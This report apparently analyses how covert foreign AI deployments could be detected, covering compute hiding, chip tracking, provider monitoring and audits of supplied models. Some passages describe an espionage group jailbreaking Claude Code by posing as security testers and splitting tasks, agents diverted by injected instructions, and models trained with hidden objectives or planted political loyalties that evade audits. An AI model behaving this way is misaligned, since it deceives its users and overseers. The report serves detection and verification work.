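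**Electricity records** have a similar problem, because other sites can look like data centres. A data centre draws a high, steady load day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use less when people go home. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously, and US authorities have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. Researchers estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. Near the lower threshold, investigators would also have to pick out a hidden site from among millions of ordinary businesses. They also need the utility's cooperation, which the host government can get more easily than a foreign one.

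Epoch found its 15% by using public sources to identify likely sites, then confirming the details with permits, company documents and satellite images. Suppliers of chillers and transformers can also help, because they know where they delivered the equipment. A building with far more cooling than its stated business needs is worth visiting.

Only an inspection inside the building is likely to settle the question, and someone has to let the inspectors in. The Commerce Department, for example, needed Singapore's help to visit Megaspeed. In a covert placement, the faction may control the site, and the host government may be divided over whether to allow an inspection.

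### Underwater data centres

Some analysts have suggested that a state could avoid detection by satellite by putting its computers on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether anyone could hide a training run with 100,000 H100s this way. Microsoft has already kept 864 servers in a steel capsule on the seabed off Orkney for two years, and a Chinese company runs commercial capsules off Hainan.

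Power and cooling would be manageable, but maintenance would be much harder. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions rose in proportion to the number of chips, a run with six times as many would be interrupted about every half hour. Technicians often fix such faults by unplugging a part or cleaning a fibre connector, which they can't do inside a sealed capsule. A determined state could install a lot of spare equipment instead, but this would be expensive and take a long time.

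Once running, the capsules would be difficult to find. Teague and colleagues calculate that a current of about 0.17 metres per second would be enough to keep the warming at the surface within natural variation, and most coastal currents are faster. The transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, but a listening buoy would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres to detect the hum, which would usually mean entering the other state's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same hum.

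An undersea site is easier to detect during construction. Only about 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the power cables the site would need. These ships carry transponders, and satellites can often spot a ship that has switched its transponder off. The steel capsules would come from a limited number of known shipyards. Repairs would also bring ships back to the same place repeatedly.

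The study concludes that a state would find it easier to hide a data centre underground or in an ordinary industrial building. This applies even more to a faction, which doesn't need 100,000 chips. The point about timing also applies to small placements, because servers are more exposed during delivery or repair than while running. However, a small placement needs only a van and a technician, which nobody tracks by satellite.

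### Large training runs and small deployments

Most of these detection methods come from proposals to limit the training of very powerful models, which involves very large facilities. At 1.3 kilowatts for each H100 and its share of the surrounding server, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. Estimates vary depending on which equipment they include. Teague and colleagues give about 70 megawatts for the chips alone and about 150 megawatts with the rest of the servers and the network.

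Running a finished model takes far fewer chips and much less power than training one. The model in the earlier example, with a trillion learned numbers, fills about 1,000 gigabytes. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers and have 1,280 gigabytes of memory (80 each), enough to hold the model and leave some working space for the requests it is handling. At 1.3 kilowatts each, they draw about 21 kilowatts, roughly as much as seven electric kettles and less than one six-thousandth of what the training cluster draws.

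With newer hardware, a single server could hold the same model, because eight B300 chips have more than 2,000 gigabytes of memory in total.

Serving more users takes more chips, because each request uses memory and processing time. Suppose one group of sixteen H100s can serve 500 officials (an invented figure). A faction that wanted to give 20,000 people access would need 40 groups, or 640 chips drawing about 830 kilowatts. That is still less than a tenth of the size at which satellite detection becomes reliable. A faction that wanted the model for a few dozen intelligence analysts would need only two servers.

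A search designed to find secret training could therefore work and still miss a faction's deployment. Lowering the minimum size would not solve the problem, because the number of innocent buildings included in the search would grow so quickly. Two servers in an office basement would look like ordinary office equipment, and the building's electricity bill would barely stand out.

The uses that matter most in a contested AI deployment, such as sorting intercepted calls during a political crisis, do not require a large data centre. But not every small deployment is dangerous. Sixteen chips cannot train a frontier model, and a faction may gain little from running one that its rivals can also obtain.

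### Following chips and people instead of buildings

Custody records are better than satellites for detecting small deployments, because they track each chip from the factory regardless of how many end up in one place. *How to Catch a GPU* makes this argument for chip tracking in general, but accepts that someone who needs fewer chips can divert them more easily on the way.

The Lui case partly supports this. If each of the 27 servers in the disputed order held the usual eight chips, the order contained 216 H100s, enough to run 13 copies of the trillion-number model described above. They would have drawn about 280 kilowatts, far too little for a satellite to detect. Prosecutors nevertheless say they can trace the order from a purchase document through a packing list to an email. A sponsor's order could leave the same kinds of records. But it might be much smaller, travel with a state's own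 couriers instead of freight companies, and produce no profits that pass through a bank.

The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026) reports that Huang told shareholders in June 2026 that smuggled chips are of little use because their owners cannot get support or repairs from Nvidia. This may be a serious handicap for a data centre with thousands of chips, but it is less serious for a pair of servers, because the sponsor can keep spares and send its own technician. An informant could, however, report each repair visit.

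Informants are probably the best hope of finding a small deployment. Cold War arms caches were found mostly through people who already knew about them, and an AI placement also needs people to install the servers, teach the faction's staff and keep the passwords. A small site has fewer potential informants, but each one knows more of the secret. The "Stop Stealing our Chips Act", which the US Senate has passed, would pay informants between 10% and 30% of the fines collected from smugglers. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, it would also protect them from dismissal and require officials to start investigating any credible report within 60 days.

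These rewards suit commercial smuggling better than covert prepositioning. A foreign intelligence service that supplies a ministry is unlikely to pay an American fine, and it may not have broken American export law if it owned the chips lawfully. A host government that fears covert placement could offer its own fixed rewards, but it would receive some false reports, since people also inform on rivals and former employers.

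Both methods can miss prepositioning that uses existing chips. Many chips are already in use around the world, and a new tracking scheme would not recover the past movements of those with poor records. More importantly, the faction may already own suitable servers, like the interior ministry's payroll machines in the invented example. The sponsor then only has to supply a model file. The serial numbers still match the register, the chips respond from the right city, and an inspector finds none missing.

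## Finding hidden access to AI models

A faction that already has computers needs only an account with a provider or a copy of a model's weights, and neither would show up in a count of chips. Who runs the model determines what investigators can find out. A provider may not know that a user is secretly acting for a state, or it may be working with the sponsor. A faction with its own copy of the weights can run the model without a provider.

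### What an unwitting provider can see

Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI look for hidden users on their own systems and publish some of what they find. They know the email address and perhaps the phone number behind an account, who pays for it, and which internet address its requests come from, though a relay such as a virtual private network (VPN) replaces that address with its own. They can also see when requests arrive and how fast. They can read the requests and the model's answers unless the customer has "zero data retention", which means the provider does not store them.

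Customer checks try to establish who is behind an account. Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that it had tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. According to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), the company's systems can demand proof of identity from users who seem to be reselling access or connecting from a country it does not serve, and it bans those who fail the check.

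Such a check identifies who opened an account, not who is using it. In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a customer's account. The activist's traffic blended in with that of the keys' owners, and the provider recorded it as theirs.

A provider can identify accounts run by the same operator by looking for features that unrelated customers seldom share. A shared internet address is weak evidence by itself, because a whole university may use one. It is stronger evidence if the accounts also share a payment method and send near-identical requests at the same moments. Anthropic found synchronised traffic and shared payment methods in accounts that it attributed to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and it used technical details attached to the requests to trace them to particular researchers there.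 It counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges across three Chinese developers.

But a cluster of accounts may identify a reseller rather than the user. One reselling network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its customers' requests. Google has reported that hostile users now get anonymous access through professional intermediaries and automated sign-up. A faction with a single account would not form a cluster, so the provider would have to detect it from its requests or hear about it from someone else.

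### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best documented case of a state secretly using a hosted model is a spying operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group the company calls GTG-1002. The hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

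The hackers told the model that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing their clients' defences. They also divided the work into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic says it eventually detected the activity because it was sustained. At its peak, the group sent several requests a second, more than a person could type. The company then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts and notifying victims as it went.

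Anthropic has not said when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot calculate how late the detection was. Detection clearly came after activation, because the hackers had already stolen data. They had also apparently passed some of their access to other teams, much as Sylvanite did.

Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, and its report does not set out the evidence for Chinese state sponsorship. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) says the company made the attribution with "high confidence", but outsiders cannot check the logs. The case shows that a state can secretly use a company's model against the company's wishes. The case is not covert prepositioning, because the group was spying for itself and there was no local faction.

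### Other cases reported in 2026

Some cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report come closer. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking user in the capital, Bangui, produced daily pro-government material for a local radio station, attacking France and the opposition. Anthropic concluded that the Russian state directed the work. This case has a foreign sponsor and a local beneficiary, but the sponsor's own operative used the account, and used it for current propaganda instead of holding it in reserve.

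The Bangui operation and an operation that Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates each used one account. The user in the second operation wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the United Nations as if they were independent witnesses from Sudan. Small-scale use can therefore sometimes be detected, even though it forms no cluster of accounts. But Anthropic learned about the Bangui network from a tip by All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian activity in Africa, not from its own monitoring.

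The content of conversations can also identify users whose account details reveal nothing. Three groups of Iranian propagandists used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to open accounts, then repeatedly told the model their institutions and roles. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a similar lapse by users who revealed what they were doing about security when they asked ChatGPT to edit their work reports.

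Providers seldom say when hidden use began, but one case gives an upper limit on how long detection took. A group of Russian freelancers opened accounts in late 2025 and early 2026 and started writing software for an armed drone swarm in mid-May. Anthropic's report covers cases the company disrupted up to August, so detection took at most about three and a half months. The group used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work. An account that a faction was keeping for a crisis might look much the same, with a plausible history and nothing suspicious until someone activated it.

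It was often unclear who had ordered the work. Anthropic had high confidence in the link to Emirati officials. Another user tried to recruit informants with access to Uyghur military units in Syria, and Anthropic had only low confidence that this user was a contractor for Chinese state security. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts only as "likely originating from China". In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news that favoured the Awami League, a party that had lost power in 2024. Some of it also suited Indian interests, but Anthropic found no evidence that the party or any state was involved.

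Each provider also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that hostile users may use different companies' models at different stages of their work. Companies can partly make up for this by sharing information. For example, Anthropic found a Kenyan propaganda account after a tip from OpenAI.

A ban may not last. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a platform that resold access to researchers in countries it does not serve. The operator returned within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention.

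### When the provider works with the sponsor

If the neighbouring state in the invented example had hosted the model through a company it controlled, instead of sending the interior ministry a copy, the company would have complete records of the ministry's use. It would also have a strong reason to leave them out of anything it showed outsiders, so its logs could be useful evidence only if someone could check them independently.

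In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper, Mauricio Baker of RAND and four co-authors divide this kind of checking into two goals. The first is to verify the uses of AI chips that the other side declares, by checking that models and outputs were produced as claimed and that the models have the properties the rules require. The second is to rule out undeclared uses. An inspector has to account for all the work done in known data centres and also establish, with the help of chip registers and searches for buildings, that there are no hidden ones. In the example, the use by the company's other customers would be declared, and the inspector would have to find the ministry's undeclared use.

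The authors propose six layers of verification, three technical and three that rely on people:

| Layer | How it would work | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep protected records of what they run | Some features are already common, but technical problems remain and an inspector may not trust the chip's supplier |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined copy data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | Could work with existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
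| Analog sensors | Meters measure power use, for example, and trusted computers check whether the declared work explains it | Could work with existing chips, but the sensors and the analysis need development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff privately report violations | Ready now; results depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Has precedents; results depend on how well people lie |
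| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Has precedents and may need no agreement, but third parties can't easily verify the findings |

The paper argues that any one layer, if states built it fully, could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would make up for each other's weaknesses. But it predicts that states could get round the technical layers until research and equipment improve substantially. Its conclusions rest on existing literature, 18 expert interviews and the authors' own analysis, not on a working system, and it had not been through formal peer review.

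### Running recorded requests again

One way to check declared uses is to take a sample of a provider's records and run the declared model on the same requests. The procedure could go as follows:

1. The provider gives the inspector digital fingerprints of the model file and of every record. A record contains a request, the output, the software version and the settings. If the provider later alters a record, its fingerprint will no longer match.
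2. The inspector chooses a random sample of the records.
3. The provider loads the sample and the model onto a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides have examined and physically secured. The cluster compares the files with the fingerprints.
4. The cluster runs the model on each request, using the recorded settings.
5. The cluster compares the new outputs with the recorded ones, and the inspector sees only whether they match.
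6. The inspector adds up the computing that all the declared requests required and compares the total with an estimate of what the data centre's chips did, for example from power meters.

Comparing the outputs is difficult because a language model normally chooses each word partly at random. The record must therefore include the seed, the number from which the software generated those random choices. Even with the same seed, two runs can differ, because chips round their results and may add the same numbers in a different order. For example, a machine that keeps three significant figures gets 1.00 if it adds 0.004 to 1.00 and then adds another 0.004, but 1.01 if it adds the two small numbers together first. A difference like this can change one word and, as a result, the rest of the output.

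The cluster can avoid the problem by checking whether the model could have chosen each word in the recorded output at that point. The inspector has to decide how much difference to allow. If the limit is too strict, honest providers will fail, and if it is too loose, a slightly altered model could pass. The working paper's list of unsolved problems also includes detecting code and data designed to fool this kind of partial check.

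As with missing chips, a random sample would probably expose a provider that had falsified many of its records. But a provider that serves a faction can leave the faction's requests out of its records instead of falsifying them, and every record in the sample will then pass.

Comparing total computing could reveal the omission, but a faction may use too little to notice. A model with a trillion parameters can run on sixteen H100s, which would be 0.16% of the chips in a data centre with 10,000. If the inspector can estimate the centre's total work only to within 1%, the faction's share is well inside the margin of error. Baker and his co-authors were addressing the use of thousands of chips for several months, which is a different problem.

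Running a request again also doesn't show who sent it. The ministry's requests could appear in the records under another customer's name, and the outputs would still match. An inspector who suspected this would need to check the customers as well as the computing. At present, an employee willing to talk is probably more useful than any of the technical layers, as with a small set of hidden servers.

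### When the faction holds the weights

Every request to a hosted model creates a record at the provider, but a faction that runs a local copy on its own chips sends the developer no logins, payments or requests after the transfer.

Transferring the file may leave evidence. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to send at one gigabit per second, and a network operator may have a record of the traffic. The sender's systems may also show who copied the file. But operators do not keep such records forever, and a ministry that regularly receives video or backups could take in a terabyte without anyone finding it odd. If a courier carried the file on a drive, the only evidence may be travel records and the courier's memory.

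Once the model is in use, the evidence is mostly on the faction's premises. Besides the hardware, there may be local logs, staff instructions and the model file. Investigators who obtain the file can compare its fingerprint with those of published models. Further training would change the fingerprint, but the model's weights might still be similar enough to those of a published model to show which one it came from. Without the file, investigators would have to try to identify the model from its outputs.

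Mali's surveillance platform illustrates how little a developer can do about a local model. Anthropic says a contractor used Claude to design the platform, which monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. The system runs on other models at the state intelligence service's own premises, so banning the contractor stopped the design work but did not affect the platform.

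The case also shows how a hosted provider can learn about a local deployment. Anthropic knew about the platform because the contractor had asked Claude for help with it. Similarly, a researcher in China used Claude to write electronic warfare software and connected the software to a separate model on an internal network. Anthropic did not report an outside sponsor in either case, but a sponsor's technician might well ask a hosted model for the same kind of help, particularly during the handover.

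A state can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, by training another model on its outputs. This is called distillation, and Anthropic says it was the purpose of the 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Closing those accounts does not remove the abilities other models have already gained.

Public weights make sponsorship much harder to infer. Suppose investigators put the chance of a foreign placement at 1% before they find a model on a ministry's servers. Suppose also that 60% of secret sponsors would supply this model, and that 40% of ministries acting alone would choose it because anyone can download it. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so the discovery raises the probability of a placement only to about 1.5%. If the model were not public, and only 0.1% of ministries could get it without a sponsor, the ratio would be 600 and the probability about 86%.

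These figures are invented, and the second result depends heavily on how often people steal or sell unpublished models, because a ministry could have bought a stolen copy from a criminal. With a public model, the developer's nationality is very weak evidence, so investigators need evidence of the relationship, such as payments or a foreign technician who set up the system.

### Comparing the three situations

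The supplier can cut off hosted access to an AI model, just as SpaceX can cut off Starlink. Whether the supplier wants to do so depends on its relationship with the sponsor.

| | Provider does not know about the sponsor | Provider works with the sponsor | Faction has the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the use | The provider, unless it stores no requests or someone else's account hides the user | The provider and probably the sponsor; outsiders see only what inspections reveal | Whoever controls the servers |
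| Who can withdraw access | The provider, though the user may return through another account | The provider or the sponsor, if they choose to | Nobody outside, except by seizing or disabling the servers and any copies |
| What a local government could inspect | Devices, payments and connections to the provider, plus any records the provider agrees to share | Devices, payments and connections to the provider | Servers, the model file, local logs and staff |

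With hosted access, a local government can find out that a ministry regularly connects to a foreign provider, but encryption normally hides the requests. The government's best source is a provider that does not want to serve the sponsor. With a local copy, most of the evidence is inside the country, so the government may be able to learn more than any foreign company could. But it has to know which building to search and be able to get inside.

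### Privacy and commercial secrecy

This monitoring affects people with no connection to a foreign state. When the Chinese company Xiaomi sent its users' conversations to Claude, Anthropic found names, email addresses and company data belonging to hundreds of people. Dissidents and journalists may use VPNs and false names for safety, so rules that catch hidden state users can catch them too. A hostile government could also demand a provider's records by claiming that its opponents had a foreign sponsor.

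Providers can reduce the harm by relying on account data and automated filters first, and asking for identity documents only when they have specific grounds for suspicion. They can also limit how long they keep requests and who may read them. Keeping no requests would protect privacy better, but investigators would lose the kind of evidence used to identify the Iranian propagandists. Anthropic argues that safe access to the most sensitive biological capabilities requires some data retention and checks on users' institutions. The company has an interest in defending its monitoring, but its cases support the narrower claim that account details alone are often not enough.

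Commercial secrecy is a bigger obstacle when inspectors want to check a provider's work, because the provider's weights, code and customer data are valuable and a rival state's inspectors might steal them. The proposed solution is to keep this material on the trusted cluster and show the inspector only the result. That would help if the cluster were secure, but it would also put the provider's secrets on a cluster that several governments had helped to set up. Much of the necessary technology does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested.

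*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes two further safeguards. Several parties would have to approve any enforcement action, and verification would cover only large-scale computing, to avoid intruding on smaller activities. The second safeguard conflicts with the search for covert prepositioning, because a faction may need only one account or two servers. To find such access, investigators would have to examine the small users that the limit is meant to protect.

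## Testing a supplied AI system for hidden behaviour

A government that buys an AI system from abroad knows where the system is and who supplied it, but may not know whether it will treat all of the country's ministries and parties alike. The supplier, or a state behind the supplier, could use a backdoor, a standing bias or a later update to make the system favour one faction.

Suppose the defence ministry in the invented example of the divided government had openly bought a model from the neighbouring state to summarise its reports. If the model had a backdoor, an unusual phrase or a particular situation in a report could trigger it, and the model might then leave out anything that damaged the interior minister. If it had a standing bias, it would always describe the interior ministry a little more favourably. If the neighbour controlled it through updates, the model could be sound on delivery,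 and the neighbour would change it when the coalition broke down.

A standing bias affects everyday answers, so a tester can find it by asking enough ordinary questions. A backdoor has no visible effect until something triggers it, so the tester has to find the trigger or examine the model's internal workings. Testing on delivery cannot find changes the supplier makes later, so the buyer also has to check each update.

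*Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Lieber Institute, 2025), by a US Army lawyer, argues that the United States should covertly corrupt the training data of its adversaries' military AI. This is a proposal rather than a documented case, and such sabotage would weaken an enemy rather than help a local faction.

| Test | What the tester needs | What it is best at finding |
|---|---|---|
| Matched requests | Ordinary use of the system | Standing bias |
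| Trigger search | Usually the model's weights | Backdoors with a fixed phrase and a fixed response |
| Internal activity | The weights, and often a second model for comparison | Backdoors with less precise triggers |
| Weight comparison | The weights and a trusted original | Changes made since the original |
| Training and update records | The supplier's data and a log of every change | Corrupted training examples and later alterations |

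### Matched requests

The simplest test uses pairs of requests that differ only in the faction they name. Suppose a tester writes 200 complaints about officials and sends each one twice, once naming the interior ministry and once the defence ministry. The model recommends an investigation for 96 of the interior ministry versions and 124 of the defence ministry versions. If the model treated the two ministries alike, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

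The gap would not show that anyone had planted it, because the model may have learned from news coverage that the defence ministry has had more scandals. Sending the same pairs to a model from an unrelated supplier helps, since a gap that appears in both models probably comes from the public record.

Testers can also use matched requests on hosted models, but these will usually miss a backdoor. If the trigger occurs in one request in 10,000, a tester who sends 400 requests has about a 4% chance of including it.

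Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, measured how well questioning can expose a planted political loyalty. The experiment used a narrower loyalty than the full secret loyalties that Banerjee and Aarne had considered beyond current models. The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen, an openly published Chinese model, to encourage extreme actions in favour of one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that would help that politician. Otherwise the models behaved like ordinary assistants. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition, and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

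The researchers then tried five kinds of questioning, with 30 attempts of each kind on each model. No attempt succeeded when the questions did not reveal which politician the model favoured, even if they drew on knowledge of the condition. When the questions named the politician, asking directly exposed the loyalty in up to 17% of attempts. On three further models, trained on a smaller share of corrupted examples, no method succeeded more than once in 30 attempts.

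A success rate of 17% is still useful because an auditor can ask many times. But Lamerton and Roger knew what they had planted, so they could discard false hits by hand. An outside auditor without that knowledge could easily be misled by them. When an automated auditor knew both the politician and the condition, the smallest trained model showed the behaviour in 40% of conversations, while the original version of the same model gave similar-looking answers in 70%. Swapping the politician's name for others gave a clearer result in another set of attempts. The favoured politician's name produced the behaviour 18% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for four other names.

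A host government probably knows which factions a neighbour would want to help, which gives it an advantage over an auditor who starts with no suspect. But it still has to guess which situations would trigger the hidden behaviour. Testing 10 factions in 50 situations, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 10,000 conversations, and the trigger might be a situation that nobody thought to include.

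### A blind audit

Auditors do better when they can examine more than a model's answers. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with a concealed objective, which was to give answers that score well with the automated systems that grade models during training, even if those answers were unhelpful. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three found it, and the one that failed was the only team without access to the model's weights and training data.

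The successful teams combined several methods, including searching the training data and analysing the model's internal activity. According to Lamerton and Roger's summary of the project, simply asking the model about its objective never worked under realistic conditions.

Four teams and one model are a small sample. The planted objective also affected many ordinary answers, which gave the teams more to notice than a loyalty that appears only in rare conversations would. The result is still a good reason for a buyer to insist on receiving the weights, and the training data if possible, instead of an account on the supplier's computers.

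### Searching for hidden triggers

A trigger search works backwards from the model to the input that sets off the hidden behaviour. Trying every possible input is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 30,000 word fragments allows 27 trillion triggers of just three fragments.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to narrow the search for the phrase that triggers a model's hidden behaviour. Models with backdoors tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor. The team's scanner gets the model to repeat some of this material, picks out recurring phrases, and tests whether any of them cause unusual internal activity or make the output unusually predictable. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which describes the same work, adds that part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour, so the scanner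 does not need the exact phrase.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

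If backdoors are rare, most alarms may be false. If 1% of supplied models contained a backdoor, and the scanner caught 88% of those but also flagged 5% of clean models, only about 15% of its alarms would be real (the 1% and 5% are invented for illustration). An alarm is therefore a good reason to investigate a model but not enough to accuse its supplier.

Microsoft also says the scanner cannot check a hosted model because it needs the model's files. It says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and may miss other types of backdoor. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, compared with a trillion in the model discussed earlier.

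Searching for a trigger is also the wrong test for a standing bias, which has none. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports that a published trigger scanner flagged none of 18 models with a planted bias and no trigger. Making the scanner more sensitive would have flagged a clean model before any biased one, because the highest score was 0.38 among the clean models and 0.24 among the biased ones. However, the text the scanner extracted from each of the 18 biased models contained fragments of the biased material, so a person reading it might have noticed a problem.

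Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to recover than fixed phrases. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for such triggers, for example the fact that the year is 2028, in models whose hidden behaviour they already knew. Their methods worked on simple demonstrations but failed in more realistic settings. This is a serious gap for contested AI deployments, because a natural trigger would be a situation such as a disputed election, which users can describe in many different ways.

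The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran a programme on backdoors, which it calls trojans, from 2020. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call trigger search arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, but say false alarms were a persistent problem. One cause is that clean models can learn accidental shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, which can look much like planted triggers.

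The programme also tested whether detectors could find backdoors that work only some of the time. In a competition with simpler models, most detectors lost little accuracy on these backdoors. In the later language-model competition, four detectors perfectly separated clean models from backdoored ones. But on a set of 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst were about as good as guessing. A perfect score on a standard test is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on a different kind of backdoor.

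### Examining internal activity

As a model processes a request, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers before it chooses any words. A tester who has the weights can record these numbers and look for requests that the model handles unusually.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a test that compares the suspect model with a second model. The tester takes a public model believed to be clean and trains it to copy the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary requests. Because those requests do not trigger the hidden behaviour, the copy does not learn it. The tester then runs both models on a wider set of requests. Where their activity differs sharply, the suspect model may be doing something that ordinary use did not reveal.

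One test case resembles a political placement. The researchers planted a slant in favour of redistributing wealth that appeared only when a user both claimed to work for the US federal government and asked for a position on policy. They ranked 518 groups of requests by how far the two models differed. The ranking scored about 0.63, where 1 means the relevant groups come first in perfect order and a random order scores 0.31. Of the four backdoors the team built itself, this one stood out least from harmless requests that resembled its trigger.

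The method also did better than chance on a real product, where it helped to reveal political censorship in one version of Qwen, although the score varied considerably with how the researchers measured the difference. They also tried to train a backdoor that would evade the method, and found that hiding the backdoor made it less effective.

The method relies on the test requests including something close to the trigger. The 518 groups were mostly ordinary questions, but the researchers had asked for a few that were close to the triggers, because they reasoned that any large collection would contain some. An auditor in a small country, working in a local language, might not have a collection that large. The method also ranks requests, so even a model with no hidden behaviour will have some at the top of the list, and somebody has to read and judge them.

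A simpler tool is the probe, a small statistical test that sorts internal activity into normal and suspicious. In the IARPA programme, probes were typically nearly perfect at recognising when a backdoor was active. But Reese and colleagues built them from examples that contained the trigger, which a real auditor would not have. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites other experiments in which probes worked about as well without such examples. Such a probe could raise an alarm while the system is running, even if nobody had found the trigger. Lamerton and Roger caution that it is unclear whether this would work on models trained to evade detection.

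Testers may also be able to recognise a trigger without being able to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German when they encountered a trigger. The models' internal signals identified the trigger almost perfectly, but some of those signals did not control the switch, so suppressing them would not necessarily have stopped it.

### Comparing weights with a trusted copy

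If a supplier claims to have delivered an unmodified public model, a tester can check this with a fingerprint alone. More often, the supplier will have trained the public model further for the customer's task, so the tester has to examine what that training changed.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that scores each model on how fine-tuning changed its weights and flags any that score higher than the clean models used for comparison. The method produced no false alarms when all the clean models had been trained in the same way, but it wrongly flagged two of six clean models trained with different settings. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After the researchers adjusted for the overall size of the changes, the method flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model among 50 suspect models.

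That study is encouraging, but its margins are thin. The gap between backdoored and clean models narrowed on other model families, and the limit for Qwen was based on a single clean model. A foreign supplier could easily use training settings unlike any the tester has seen. Reese and colleagues also found that examining weights alone works best on small models and is much less effective on large ones. If the supplier trained its model from scratch, the tester may have no trusted original to compare it with.

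### Training records and updates

An auditor who has the training data can look for corrupted examples directly. Lamerton and Roger tested this by having a second AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate 100 randomly chosen conversations from each training set for suspicious content. When 12.5% of the set was corrupted, Claude Haiku gave its highest suspicion rating to seven conversations, five of which were corrupted. When about 3% was corrupted, it gave that rating to three conversations, one of which was corrupted.

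One real example is enough to start an investigation, so this result is better than any the questioning methods achieved. But random samples work poorly when corrupted examples are very rare. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor during a model's initial training. If those 250 were among 100 million documents, an auditor who read 10,000 at random would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing at least one. Some corrupted data may also look harmless to a monitor.

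A bigger obstacle is that the supplier holds the data. A dishonest supplier can provide a clean dataset and claim that it trained the model on that. To check this claim, the auditor would need to repeat the training or have evidence recorded during the original training. The method is therefore most useful when an honest supplier suspects that an employee or an outsider has tampered with its data.

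Updates need their own records because a supplier can change how the system behaves without changing the model's weights. Many systems add standing instructions to each request, and a supplier could alter them to favour one ministry. It could also change the software that chooses which documents the model sees. A buyer should therefore fingerprint the instructions and software as well as the weights, and keep the previous version of all three.

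Testing is easier if the tester also has the system's previous version, because the tester can send the same matched requests to both versions and compare the answers. If the old version treated the two ministries alike and the new one does not, the update is the likely cause, and the gap is less likely to come from the public record.

None of this works well on a hosted model. The supplier can change the model without telling anyone, and could in principle give the testers one version and the interior ministry another. The buyer can repeat its matched requests at irregular intervals from ordinary staff accounts, but it can't inspect what has changed.

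### What government evaluators have found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests foreign models for the American government. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. It reported poor security and a political slant:

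- Software agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. In simulations, the diverted agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.
- With a common technique for getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
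- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

CAISI has a stake in the comparison because it takes its instructions from a plan to keep American AI in the lead. The commerce secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". But the gaps in the results are large, and other researchers can test the published models.

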